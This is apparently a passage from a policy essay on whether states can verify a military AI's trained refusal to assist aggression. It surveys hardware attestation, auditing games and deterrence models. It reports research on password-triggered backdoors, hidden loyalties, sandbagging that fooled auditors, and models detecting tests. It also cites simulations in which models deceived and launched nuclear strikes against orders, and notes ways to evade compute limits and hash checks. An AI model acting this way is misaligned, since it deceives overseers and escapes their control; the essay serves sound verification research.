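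Layers that cover the same subgoal back each other up, because a cheater has to get past all of them. But a cheater needs to defeat only one subgoal, and will choose the easiest. If the layers work independently, and layer *j* has a chance *p*ᵢⱼ of catching a violation of subgoal *i*, the chance of catching that violation is

*P*ᵢ = 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ₁)(1 − *p*ᵢ₂)(1 − *p*ᵢ₃)…,

and the strength of the whole regime is the smallest *P*ᵢ. Suppose three layers each have a 50% chance of noticing secret work in a known data centre. Together they have an 87.5% chance. If only one layer can find hidden data centres, and its chance is 20%, the regime's strength is 20%, because a sensible cheater will build a hidden data centre.

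In Milburn and Watman's calculation, each stage of a missile programme added to the chance of catching it. A cheater who can choose between subgoals, however, is harder to catch. Baker and colleagues qualify this by noting that the route with the lowest risk of detection may be too expensive, and that a cheater may spread small violations over several routes. The layers also help one another in ways the formula leaves out, since sabotaging a chip's security requires people who may reveal it.

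### What satellites can see

Satellites have a smaller role in this design than they had among the national technical means of the 1970s. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could evade detection.

The largest data centres are nonetheless hard to miss. One H100, an NVIDIA chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draws about as much electricity as an average American home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, notes that hundreds of thousands of these chips use as much as a small city, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that carry this much power.

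Cooling equipment reveals somewhat smaller sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s need about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, where a row of large cooling towers would look out of place. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

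These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal a site with 10,000 chips and possibly, with difficulty, one with 100,000. They use data from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has located the buildings for only 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

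Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, used NASA's TEMPO satellite to measure exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis with about 770,000 chips. They first detected the plant's plume in December 2025. After February 2026 the plant emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times what its permit implied. Most of its turbines lacked the pollution controls the permit assumed, and Gauld and colleagues say their method would have detected nothing at the permitted level. A state could therefore hide a data centre from this method by cleaning the exhaust, or by taking power from the grid.

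Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that heat sensors would probably miss a working data centre on the seabed except in shallow, calm water. Satellites would be more likely to detect its construction, which needs large shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. Repairs would be a serious problem for a cheating state. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

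Satellites show where computing might be happening but reveal little about its purpose. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Programs that also use data from inside the data centre have identified training with 95% accuracy, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against an owner trying to fool them. Outside sensors also cannot detect whether a model would refuse to plan an invasion.

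### Retraining below any threshold

Most proposed rules apply above a set amount of computing, which suits the training of a large new model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, finds that existing thresholds count only training, not use of the finished model. It also lists fine-tuning, a common form of retraining, as a way to stay below them.

Lower thresholds would not help much. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the strictest is the 2025 draft treaty. It would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose that a state retrains a model with a trillion weights on 10 million tokens, which is probably more than it would need to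 remove one kind of refusal. This takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

about 1,700 times less than the limit. Sixteen H100s, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in under three hours.

Limits on the connections between chips have the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing data centres into groups of 128 chips, connected by links that can carry text but are far too slow for training across groups. This would make it very hard to build a large new model in secret. But Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on many groups of 128 chips, each holding a complete copy of the model, so a single group would be large enough to retrain a model of that size.

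### Checking identity in place of behaviour

Advocates of verification have a better reply, which is that inspectors could look for the result of retraining instead of the retraining itself. Inspectors would test a model once, as thoroughly as they liked, and approve it. Afterwards they would check only that the copies in use were identical to the approved one. A retrained copy would fail this check however little computing the retraining took. Inspectors would then verify a promise about behaviour by identifying which model was present, much as they used a neutron detector to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s.

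The check relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash. Inspectors record the hash of the approved model, and the machines in the field report the hash of the model they have loaded. To make the report believable, the hardware has to provide attestation, or cryptographic evidence of what it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the usual procedure:

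1. The inspector sends the machine a random number, so that it cannot replay an old answer.
2. A protected area of the processor measures the software it has loaded.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The inspector checks the signature, the number and the measurement against the approved version.

Researchers have built much of this for commercial uses. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a protected area of a processor audits a model, ties the result to the model's hash, and later loads only a model with the same hash. An operator could evade this check by leaving the approved weights alone and adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the adapter in the hash. An operator could also show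 the checker one file and then load another. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) prevents this by passing the exact data it has checked straight to the software that runs the model.

Inspectors can also compare a model's answers with those of a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random choices a model makes while writing, so an identical copy should produce almost exactly the same text. It distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) has the operator commit to a record of the model's internal calculations and then recompute a few randomly chosen ones with the approved weights. This takes the operator milliseconds, while a full mathematical proof takes minutes. However, it guarantees only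 that the inspector will notice a substitute whose behaviour differs substantially. A model that no longer refuses one type of request but otherwise answers as before might go undetected, whereas a hash would reveal the change.

Scher and Thiergart apply the idea to AI systems that developers train to refuse to break international agreements, which is close to an anti-aggression commitment. Inspectors would rerun parts of the training to confirm that it followed the agreed specification, and attestation would then show that nobody had altered the model since. In 2024 they estimated that matching the hashes of tested and deployed models would be ready in one to four years. For the trained refusal itself, they gave a range of one to 100 years, with a question mark after the 100. One worry is that a developer could secretly train the model to drop its refusals when given a password. If inspectors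 missed this and approved the model, the hashes would still match.

The hardware is another weakness, because attestation proves nothing to a government that doubts the chip or its maker. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing worked on only one chip at a time, and NVIDIA had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. *Beyond Training* rates attestation of running models as "near-term", which on its scale means roughly two to three years away. But the rating reflects whether companies already sell the underlying technology, so it does not show that a treaty could rely on it.

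Attestation also covers only participating machines, and a secret copy could run on just a few machines outside the scheme. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about ten chips were enough to run some of the best models of 2024, roughly a thousandth of the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. The identity check can therefore provide good evidence that the fielded model is the approved one, but very little evidence that no other model exists.

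Proposals to close this gap try to control the weights or the chips. A state could keep the approved weights in a few closely watched buildings, or encrypt them so that only certain chips can read them. More ambitiously, each AI chip could carry a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor beside the chip that checks what it is doing and can block forbidden work. An enclosure around them would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. If almost every capable chip had a FlexHEG, there would be almost no capable chips left on which to run a secret copy. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. FlexHEGs were still a design when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they listed tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved problems.

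### Weapons and closed military networks

These methods are easiest to apply in a commercial data centre, where inspectors can enter without learning anything about the state's armed forces. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. But an anti-aggression commitment mostly concerns systems inside those sites. A planning model at a military headquarters works with a state's most secret documents, and the state will probably want to train it further on some of them. Each new version would need fresh approval.

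Attestation can keep the documents secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes hardware that signs a cryptographic commitment to the model's inputs, which fixes what they were without revealing them. But the inspector must still send the machine a random number and receive its answer. Military commanders isolate important networks to keep intruders out, and would be reluctant to open a channel for a rival. Replying could also reveal the position of a submarine or drone. The machine could store signed records for inspectors to collect later, but violations would then take longer to detect.

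Another problem is that many weapons could run a small model on ordinary processors or consumer graphics chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Tracking every such chip would mean tracking a large part of the electronics industry. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, and that their methods do not necessarily cover it.

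According to Mauricio Baker's history of nuclear inspections, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more. Two governments could likewise start with commercial data centres and later let inspectors open a random sample of weapons. The sample would reveal less than it did for missiles, because an army could change the model in every drone with a software update after the inspectors left.

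## The case that trained behaviour cannot be verified

An identity check can show that a drone is running the approved model, but this helps only if the inspectors were right to approve it. Sceptics doubt that inspectors could know enough to make that judgement. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the neutron detector that distinguished SS-20 missiles from SS-25s, because experts on either side could check the detector's readings.

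There is no comparably authoritative measurement of what an AI model will do. The nearest candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a model's internal calculations down into concepts and steps that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that its methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept. A suspicious foreign government would presumably be harder to convince than those experts.

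Inspectors with a neutron detector also had an easier task, because they had to establish only which of two known missiles was in front of them. Inspectors of a model would have to predict how it will respond to requests that nobody has made yet, perhaps in a crisis unlike any of their tests. The model's owner may not know either, so a state could make the promise in good faith and be wrong about its own systems. Patell and Guest point out that developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse a given kind of request, and that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo trained refusals.

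Simulated crises give some support to this worry. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five off-the-shelf models played national decision-makers, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear weapons. All five showed a tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 newer models, the researchers found unprompted catastrophic behaviour and deception, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armies used such models today. The results are a good reason not to assume restraint, but they are weaker evidence that inspectors could not detect its absence, because the researchers observed this behaviour, including the deception, in their own simulations.

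Patell and Guest draw on Baker and colleagues for their two claims, that the known systems lack the propensity and that no unknown systems exist, and for the judgement that both are hard to verify. The advocates of layered hardware checks and the sceptics therefore largely agree about what is hard to verify.

### Arms control designed for counting

Some critics think AI is unsuited to arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and a treaty can cap. They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and part of a protein design that evening, with "no inspectable change in inventory", and that computing time, weights and engineering talent are all hard to inspect or cap. They wrote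 the paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank where Dodge is a research scholar. Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. According to a note at the end of the paper, Anthropic's Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

Much of the rest is about politics. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement, cheat, and rely on American courts to hold American companies to it. They cite the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew that Germany was violating it and did nothing. They propose instead that the United States deny its rivals chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access without asking for anyone's agreement.

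The political argument would count against arms control with China over almost any weapon, so it adds little about AI in particular. The technical argument is hard to square with the recommendation to deny China chips. Denying them requires knowing where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg concede that some chips get past current controls. If a government could control chips well enough to keep them from China, it is hard to see why inspectors working with China's consent could not count them.

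Part of the objection would not apply to an anti-aggression commitment, because it limits neither the number of models nor their general usefulness. A model could still write briefs and design proteins as long as it refused one kind of task. But Dodge and Hochberg are right that nothing visible changes when the same model switches tasks.

Mittelsteadt (2021) addressed similar difficulties in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Machine-learning software is often unintelligible even to engineers, it leaves few visible signs, and its owners want to keep it secret. Mittelsteadt therefore suggested checking what an AI system can control rather than how it is disposed to behave. In an armed drone, inspectors would examine only the parts that fire the weapon and trace where the firing commands come from. They would assume that the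 parts closed to inspection contained AI. If a firing command could come from one of those parts, they could not certify that a human was in control.

This would suit a promise that humans decide when to use force, like the one Bessent described. It would be much less useful for an anti-aggression commitment, because a planning model that isn't connected to any weapon can still help start a war by writing a document that an officer reads and carries out.

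### Searching for a hidden disposition

Researchers have used auditing games to measure how well auditors find what a model conceals. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game Anthropic ran in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers. Four teams with differing access investigated, and three found the objective.

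Anthropic researchers later had AI agents replay the game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the figures may be somewhat too high. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to winning. Treaty inspectors would have both only if the state gave them the weights and a genuine copy of the data.

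AuditBench widened the test to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, all trained not to disclose those behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is fairly close to what a treaty inspector might look for. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. On the models hardest to audit, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

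Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Sheshadri and colleagues note that indiscriminate flattery is visible in most conversations, whereas the secret loyalty often never appeared under ordinary questioning. Tools that read the models' internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best methods that did not read it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better.

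The scoring was lenient about false accusations. A government would soon lose confidence in an inspector who made ten accusations and got at least nine of them wrong. Every model in the benchmark also had something to find, so the results cannot show how often the auditor would have accused a model with nothing to find.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could tell honest models from ones that sandbag, meaning they hide what they can do during a test. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were honest but could have odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours,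 with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the two and a half that coin-tossing would average.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team of auditors and so few models cannot give a reliable detection rate. But they liken their set-up to a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, which makes it more like a treaty inspection than a search for accidental faults. Their most effective technique, training a model on a single correct example of the test task, restored the full ability of every sandbagger. This technique would be of little use for checking restraint, because an inspector who retrained a model until it planned an invasion would learn only that it had the ability to do so, and an anti-aggression commitment allows that ability.

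A secret allegiance is closer to the treaty problem than a hidden ability is. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested small and medium-sized models that encouraged extreme harmful acts in favour of one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors used five fixed techniques and could prompt the models but not look inside them. Auditors who did not know which politician a model favoured detected nothing, even if they knew what circumstances triggered the behaviour. When they knew the politician, up to 17% of responses revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and technique.

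Treaty inspectors would at least know which state a model might secretly serve. They could also keep asking, which makes the 17% rate less discouraging. But three other models with the same loyalty gave only 2 revealing responses out of 450. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the circumstances did better, but it also drew loyal-looking answers from models that had never been trained to be loyal, including 70% of the time from the smallest one.

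Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read random samples flagged harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although at that level only one of its three most serious warnings was correct. A deceitful state could hand over data other than what it trained on. Rerunning parts of the training, as Scher and Thiergart propose, would make that harder. But Lamerton and Roger warn that someone could also craft data to get past a monitor.

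Detecting a change in a model seems to be easier than discovering a disposition from scratch. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrowed the procedure that laboratories use to calibrate a scale. He first compared two sets of answers from the same model to measure how much they differed by chance. He then trained two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and measured how their answers shifted. The method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

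One of Kaplan's models could reason at length before answering, which hid the change almost completely. When three-quarters of its training examples were harmful, its answers still looked like those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Inspectors using this method would have to test a model in every setting the army might use. They would also need a starting point they could trust, because the method measures how far a model has moved from its earlier behaviour and cannot show that that behaviour was acceptable.

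### Models that recognise a test

Every behavioural audit depends on the model acting much the same in front of auditors as it does elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares a model that behaves differently under audit to malware that detects an analyst's test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target.

Models can tell many tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 of them from tests, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best, which suggests that the problem may grow.

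Li and colleagues did not measure whether models act on their ability to recognise a test, however, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested made it more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models, and another study in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

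Doubt alone can prevent an audit from reaching a conclusion. Kaplan reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator could not tell how much the model's good behaviour showed about its alignment, though it had not caught the model misbehaving. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, identifies an evaluator in this position as Apollo Research.

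Auditors can try to make their tests more realistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes giving an automated auditor the real instructions, tools and code that a model works with in ordinary use. The auditor's score for passing off tests as real work rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested models cheated about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring. To do the same for a military planning model, inspectors would need an army's actual orders, planning software and staff documents, which few armies would give to a rival.

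### What changes when a state wants to deceive

Companies audit their models to find faults they do not want. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) records that Anthropic relied on simulated scenarios, interpretability work, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals. A state with something to hide would control inspectors' access to most of this kind of evidence.

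A state could also rehearse by running the same kinds of audit on its own model before the inspectors arrived, and present the model only once it passed. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models and auditing agent so that other researchers could improve on them. The state would have far more people and computing power than the small team that defeated the auditors in the sandbagging game. But inspectors would also have more than 240 person-hours and could develop methods in secret, so the published results are only a rough guide to how a real inspection would go.

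Deception matters most when the inspectors find nothing. The Anthropic researchers who built the auditing agents ask how anyone can rule out serious problems that an audit did not surface. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has hidden a disposition to assist with aggression. Its inspectors match the best AuditBench tool, finding 58% of hidden dispositions, and never accuse an honest state. If they find nothing, the chance that the rival is deceiving them is

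(0.2 × 0.42) ÷ (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 0.095,

or a little under 10%. If they find only 22.2%, as on the hardest models, a clean audit lowers the chance from 20% to about 16%. The inspectors have learned something in both cases, but they have not shown that the disposition is absent.

### Impossible or immature

One part of the sceptical case comes close to showing that verification is impossible. If a state trains a model to drop its refusals when given a password, inspectors cannot expect to discover this by asking the model questions. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, possible values. At a billion attempts a second, trying them all would take about 100,000 years. Better questions would not help, because the model could behave impeccably whenever it is asked something without the password.

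This applies only to inspectors who must work from outside. The password's effect must come from something in the weights, so inspectors who held the weights could look for it. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which fairly simple readings of a model's internal activity detected such hidden triggers. In Kaplan's experiment, internal readings changed steadily with the harmful training even while the model's answers looked unchanged. Whether such methods would work on a model whose makers had trained it to defeat them is an open question. In the sandbagging game, internal readings correctly identified one of the sandbaggers, but the honest models' odd habits also caused false alarms.

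Inspectors might instead try to train any hidden trigger out of a model before approving it. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which triggers survived safety training, and in which training against them sometimes made them harder to detect.

The evidence on inspection with full access therefore suggests immature methods more than a permanent barrier. Fujimoto and Benz seem to agree, since they call on AI researchers to develop the missing tools and suggest that states negotiate over which weights, code, training data and logs to share. Besides a higher success rate, a mature method would need error rates that both governments knew and had agreed on before a dispute began, covering how often it misses a hidden disposition and how often it wrongly flags a model that has none. Kaplan's calibration is a small step in that direction. Even then, some uncertainty about behaviour in unforeseen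 situations would probably remain.

Secrecy and undeclared systems are a separate obstacle, because even a perfect method for reading a model's disposition would be useless on a model that inspectors never saw or whose weights the state withheld. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation. They attribute this to the large number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the overlap between civilian and military work. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

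## The case for accepting incomplete verification

Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) that US officials had rated the Biological Weapons Convention's verifiability as low throughout the negotiations, and that the Senate ratified it anyway. Joining such an agreement can be reasonable if it is likely to change what the other side does, even when many violations would go undetected.

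Incomplete verification might still deter cheating. Woolf lists three purposes of verification provisions: to deter cheating, to make it more complicated and expensive, and to detect it sooner. Inspectors can achieve the first two without catching anyone. Krass guessed that a 30% chance of detection might be enough to deter a secret nuclear test. A recent economic model can be used to calculate such a figure.

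### How much detection deters cheating

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two countries to pause development of the most capable AI. Each government either keeps to the pause or secretly carries on. In the main example, both countries have the same four payoffs, in arbitrary units:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It cheats, and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
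| Both countries keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival gets ahead | 0.6 |

The payoffs combine the risk of a catastrophe, the value of controlling powerful AI, and the cost of development. Survival is worth 1 and sole control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth

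(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5,

and a successful breakout is worth

(1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether its rival pauses or advances. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. So both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring changes this by making a breakout risky. If a country cheats, evidence of it turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The other country has a response window of *w* months. The chance that at least one finding arrives within the window is

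1 − e^(−*mw*), where e is about 2.718.

After a timely finding, the other country resumes its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. If *p* is the chance of a timely finding, cheating is worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) on average. Keeping to the pause is at least as good when

*p* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32.

A 32% chance of detection is therefore enough. With this value, the formula for findings gives *m* = 0.383/*w* as the lowest rate that deters cheating. With a 12-month window, this is about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. The inspectors can deter cheating even though they would usually take far longer than the window to discover it.

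Each country must also gain more from a mutual pause than it loses from monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 units for every finding a month that the system can produce, and a mutual pause raises it by 1.5 units compared with a race. Each country will therefore accept a system that can produce at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. Deterrence with a 12-month window requires only 0.032, so the two countries can reach an agreement. If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed for deterrence would lower their payoffs by more than the pause raises them.

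In Gan's scenario the window shrinks because both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can use more of them. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need only 5.74 months. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The window after an AI model's retraining might be only days.

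### Why deterrence is not safety

At the 32% threshold, a country that tries to break out anyway has a 68% chance of success. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating without giving the other country the protection that Nitze's definition was meant to secure.

A government might cheat despite the monitoring because it values a successful breakout more than its rival realised. Suppose it values one at 4.0, when its rival assumed 3.2. With a 32% chance of detection, cheating is then worth about 3.0 on average, compared with 2.5 for complying. The rival would have to raise the chance of detection to 50% to remove the gain from cheating.

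Gan's formula for the stricter standard is that the countries need at least ln(1/*β*)/*w* findings a month to keep a breakout's chance of success below *β*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Keeping it below 10% with a 12-month window takes about 0.19 findings a month, which is six times the rate needed for deterrence and more than three times the most the countries would pay for. Even at that maximum, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. In this model, an agreement can therefore be worth making even if it falls well short of effective verification.

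The deterrent also depends on the other country responding. In the main example it would, because resuming its programme is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6. But those payoffs are based on milder risks than Gan's simulation of AI development, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the simulated risks, the leading country would rather let its rival get ahead than join the race, so at first no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat to respond becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

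These numbers are illustrative. Gan states that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also assumes there are no false alarms, and its monitoring cost leaves out the military secrets that inspections might expose.

The model is about a pause in development, in which a cheater needs months of work to gain a lead. A state that breaks an anti-aggression commitment may need only to retrain an AI model it already has, and it gains from a successful attack. If its rival discovers the retraining first, the state might restore the old model and lose little. A low chance of detection deters a state only if it loses a lot when discovered. In Gan's example, if the cheater's payoff after discovery were 2.3 instead of 1.0, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 78%.

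### Promises that nobody could check

Governments have made military promises without any way of verifying them. In January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that they would stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries by 30 May. In their declaration, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), they described this as the first time in nearly half a century that the two countries would not operate their nuclear forces day to day as if they were adversaries.

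The change mostly involved computer settings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile systems then held no targeting information. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant setting, so the Air Force set it to open ocean. Crews could restore the old targets in "seconds to minutes". The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* noted that neither government had let outside observers confirm the new settings.

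Detargeting is probably the closest precedent for an anti-aggression commitment. Each state kept its weapons and promised only to change an internal setting, which it could quickly and invisibly change back. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* recounts that critics called the agreement unverifiable and said it had no practical military significance. Its defenders valued it as a symbol of better relations. They also thought that a missile launched by accident would now miss, but Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, claimed that a Russian one would automatically revert to its previous target.

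Preventing accidents is a valid reason to accept unverified restraint in AI systems. A model trained to refuse aggression might avoid escalating a crisis on its own. But this benefit depends on whether the training works, just as the benefit of detargeting depended on how Russian missiles behaved after an accidental launch.

No-first-use declarations such as China's are another precedent. The Soviet Union made one in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, including those that never made such a pledge, so the record cannot show whether the pledges restrained anyone.

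The 2002 Moscow Treaty looks like a better test. The United States and Russia each promised to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, and the treaty had no verification provisions of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2011) notes that both sides reportedly implemented it smoothly. But until December 2009, American and Russian inspectors working under the 1991 START treaty were still collecting much of the relevant information.

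The United States also depended little on Russian compliance. *Senate Reviews U.S.-Russian Nuclear Reductions Treaty* (Boese, 2002) quotes Secretary of State Colin Powell telling senators that "what we are doing in this treaty, we were going to do anyway". Powell said that the administration had not sought new verification measures, because Russia no longer determined the size of the American arsenal. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld instead said that officials had repeatedly raised verification but had run out of time.

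The Moscow Treaty was also very hard to break. Its only limit was to take effect at the end of 2012, so either country could have increased its forces before then without violating it. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, nearly two years before that date. The Moscow Treaty shows that rivals will sign an unverified agreement when neither has much reason to cheat. States would want an anti-aggression commitment for the opposite situation, in which one of them might gain a great deal by attacking.

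Governments nonetheless often accept agreements without verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Smaller shares provided for independent verification, for reports by the states themselves, or only for consultation. These figures do not measure how well governments kept the agreements. Wan and colleagues consider agreements without oversight fragile, because nothing slows their collapse once trust fails.

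Fear of retaliation can sometimes secure compliance without inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), point out that not every successful arms control treaty has formal verification, and that even partial success can improve stability and reduce harm. They cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war, and that a violation by one side almost always led the other to violate them too. Early in the Second World War, for example, Hitler refrained from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. This restraint collapsed in August 1940, after German bombers hit central London by mistake.

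Reciprocity of this kind works only if each side can see the other's violations. Londoners knew when they were being bombed, but a government would not know that its rival's planning model had stopped refusing to plan an invasion. If it found out only when the invasion began, it could retaliate but could no longer prepare. The threat of retaliation would still have some deterrent value, but it would deter the invasion rather than the breach of the AI commitment, and armed forces already try to deter invasions without such a commitment.

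### Promises that are expensive to break

A state that cannot prove its restraint might make its promise more believable by paying for it. Political scientists call this a costly signal. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of cost:

- A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its promise, for example by making the promise publicly and putting its reputation at risk.
- It pays a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does afterwards.
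- It pays an instalment cost in the future, again whatever it does.
- It pays a reducible cost at the start and recovers it by keeping its promise. A state might house many of its AI chips in another country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked anyone.

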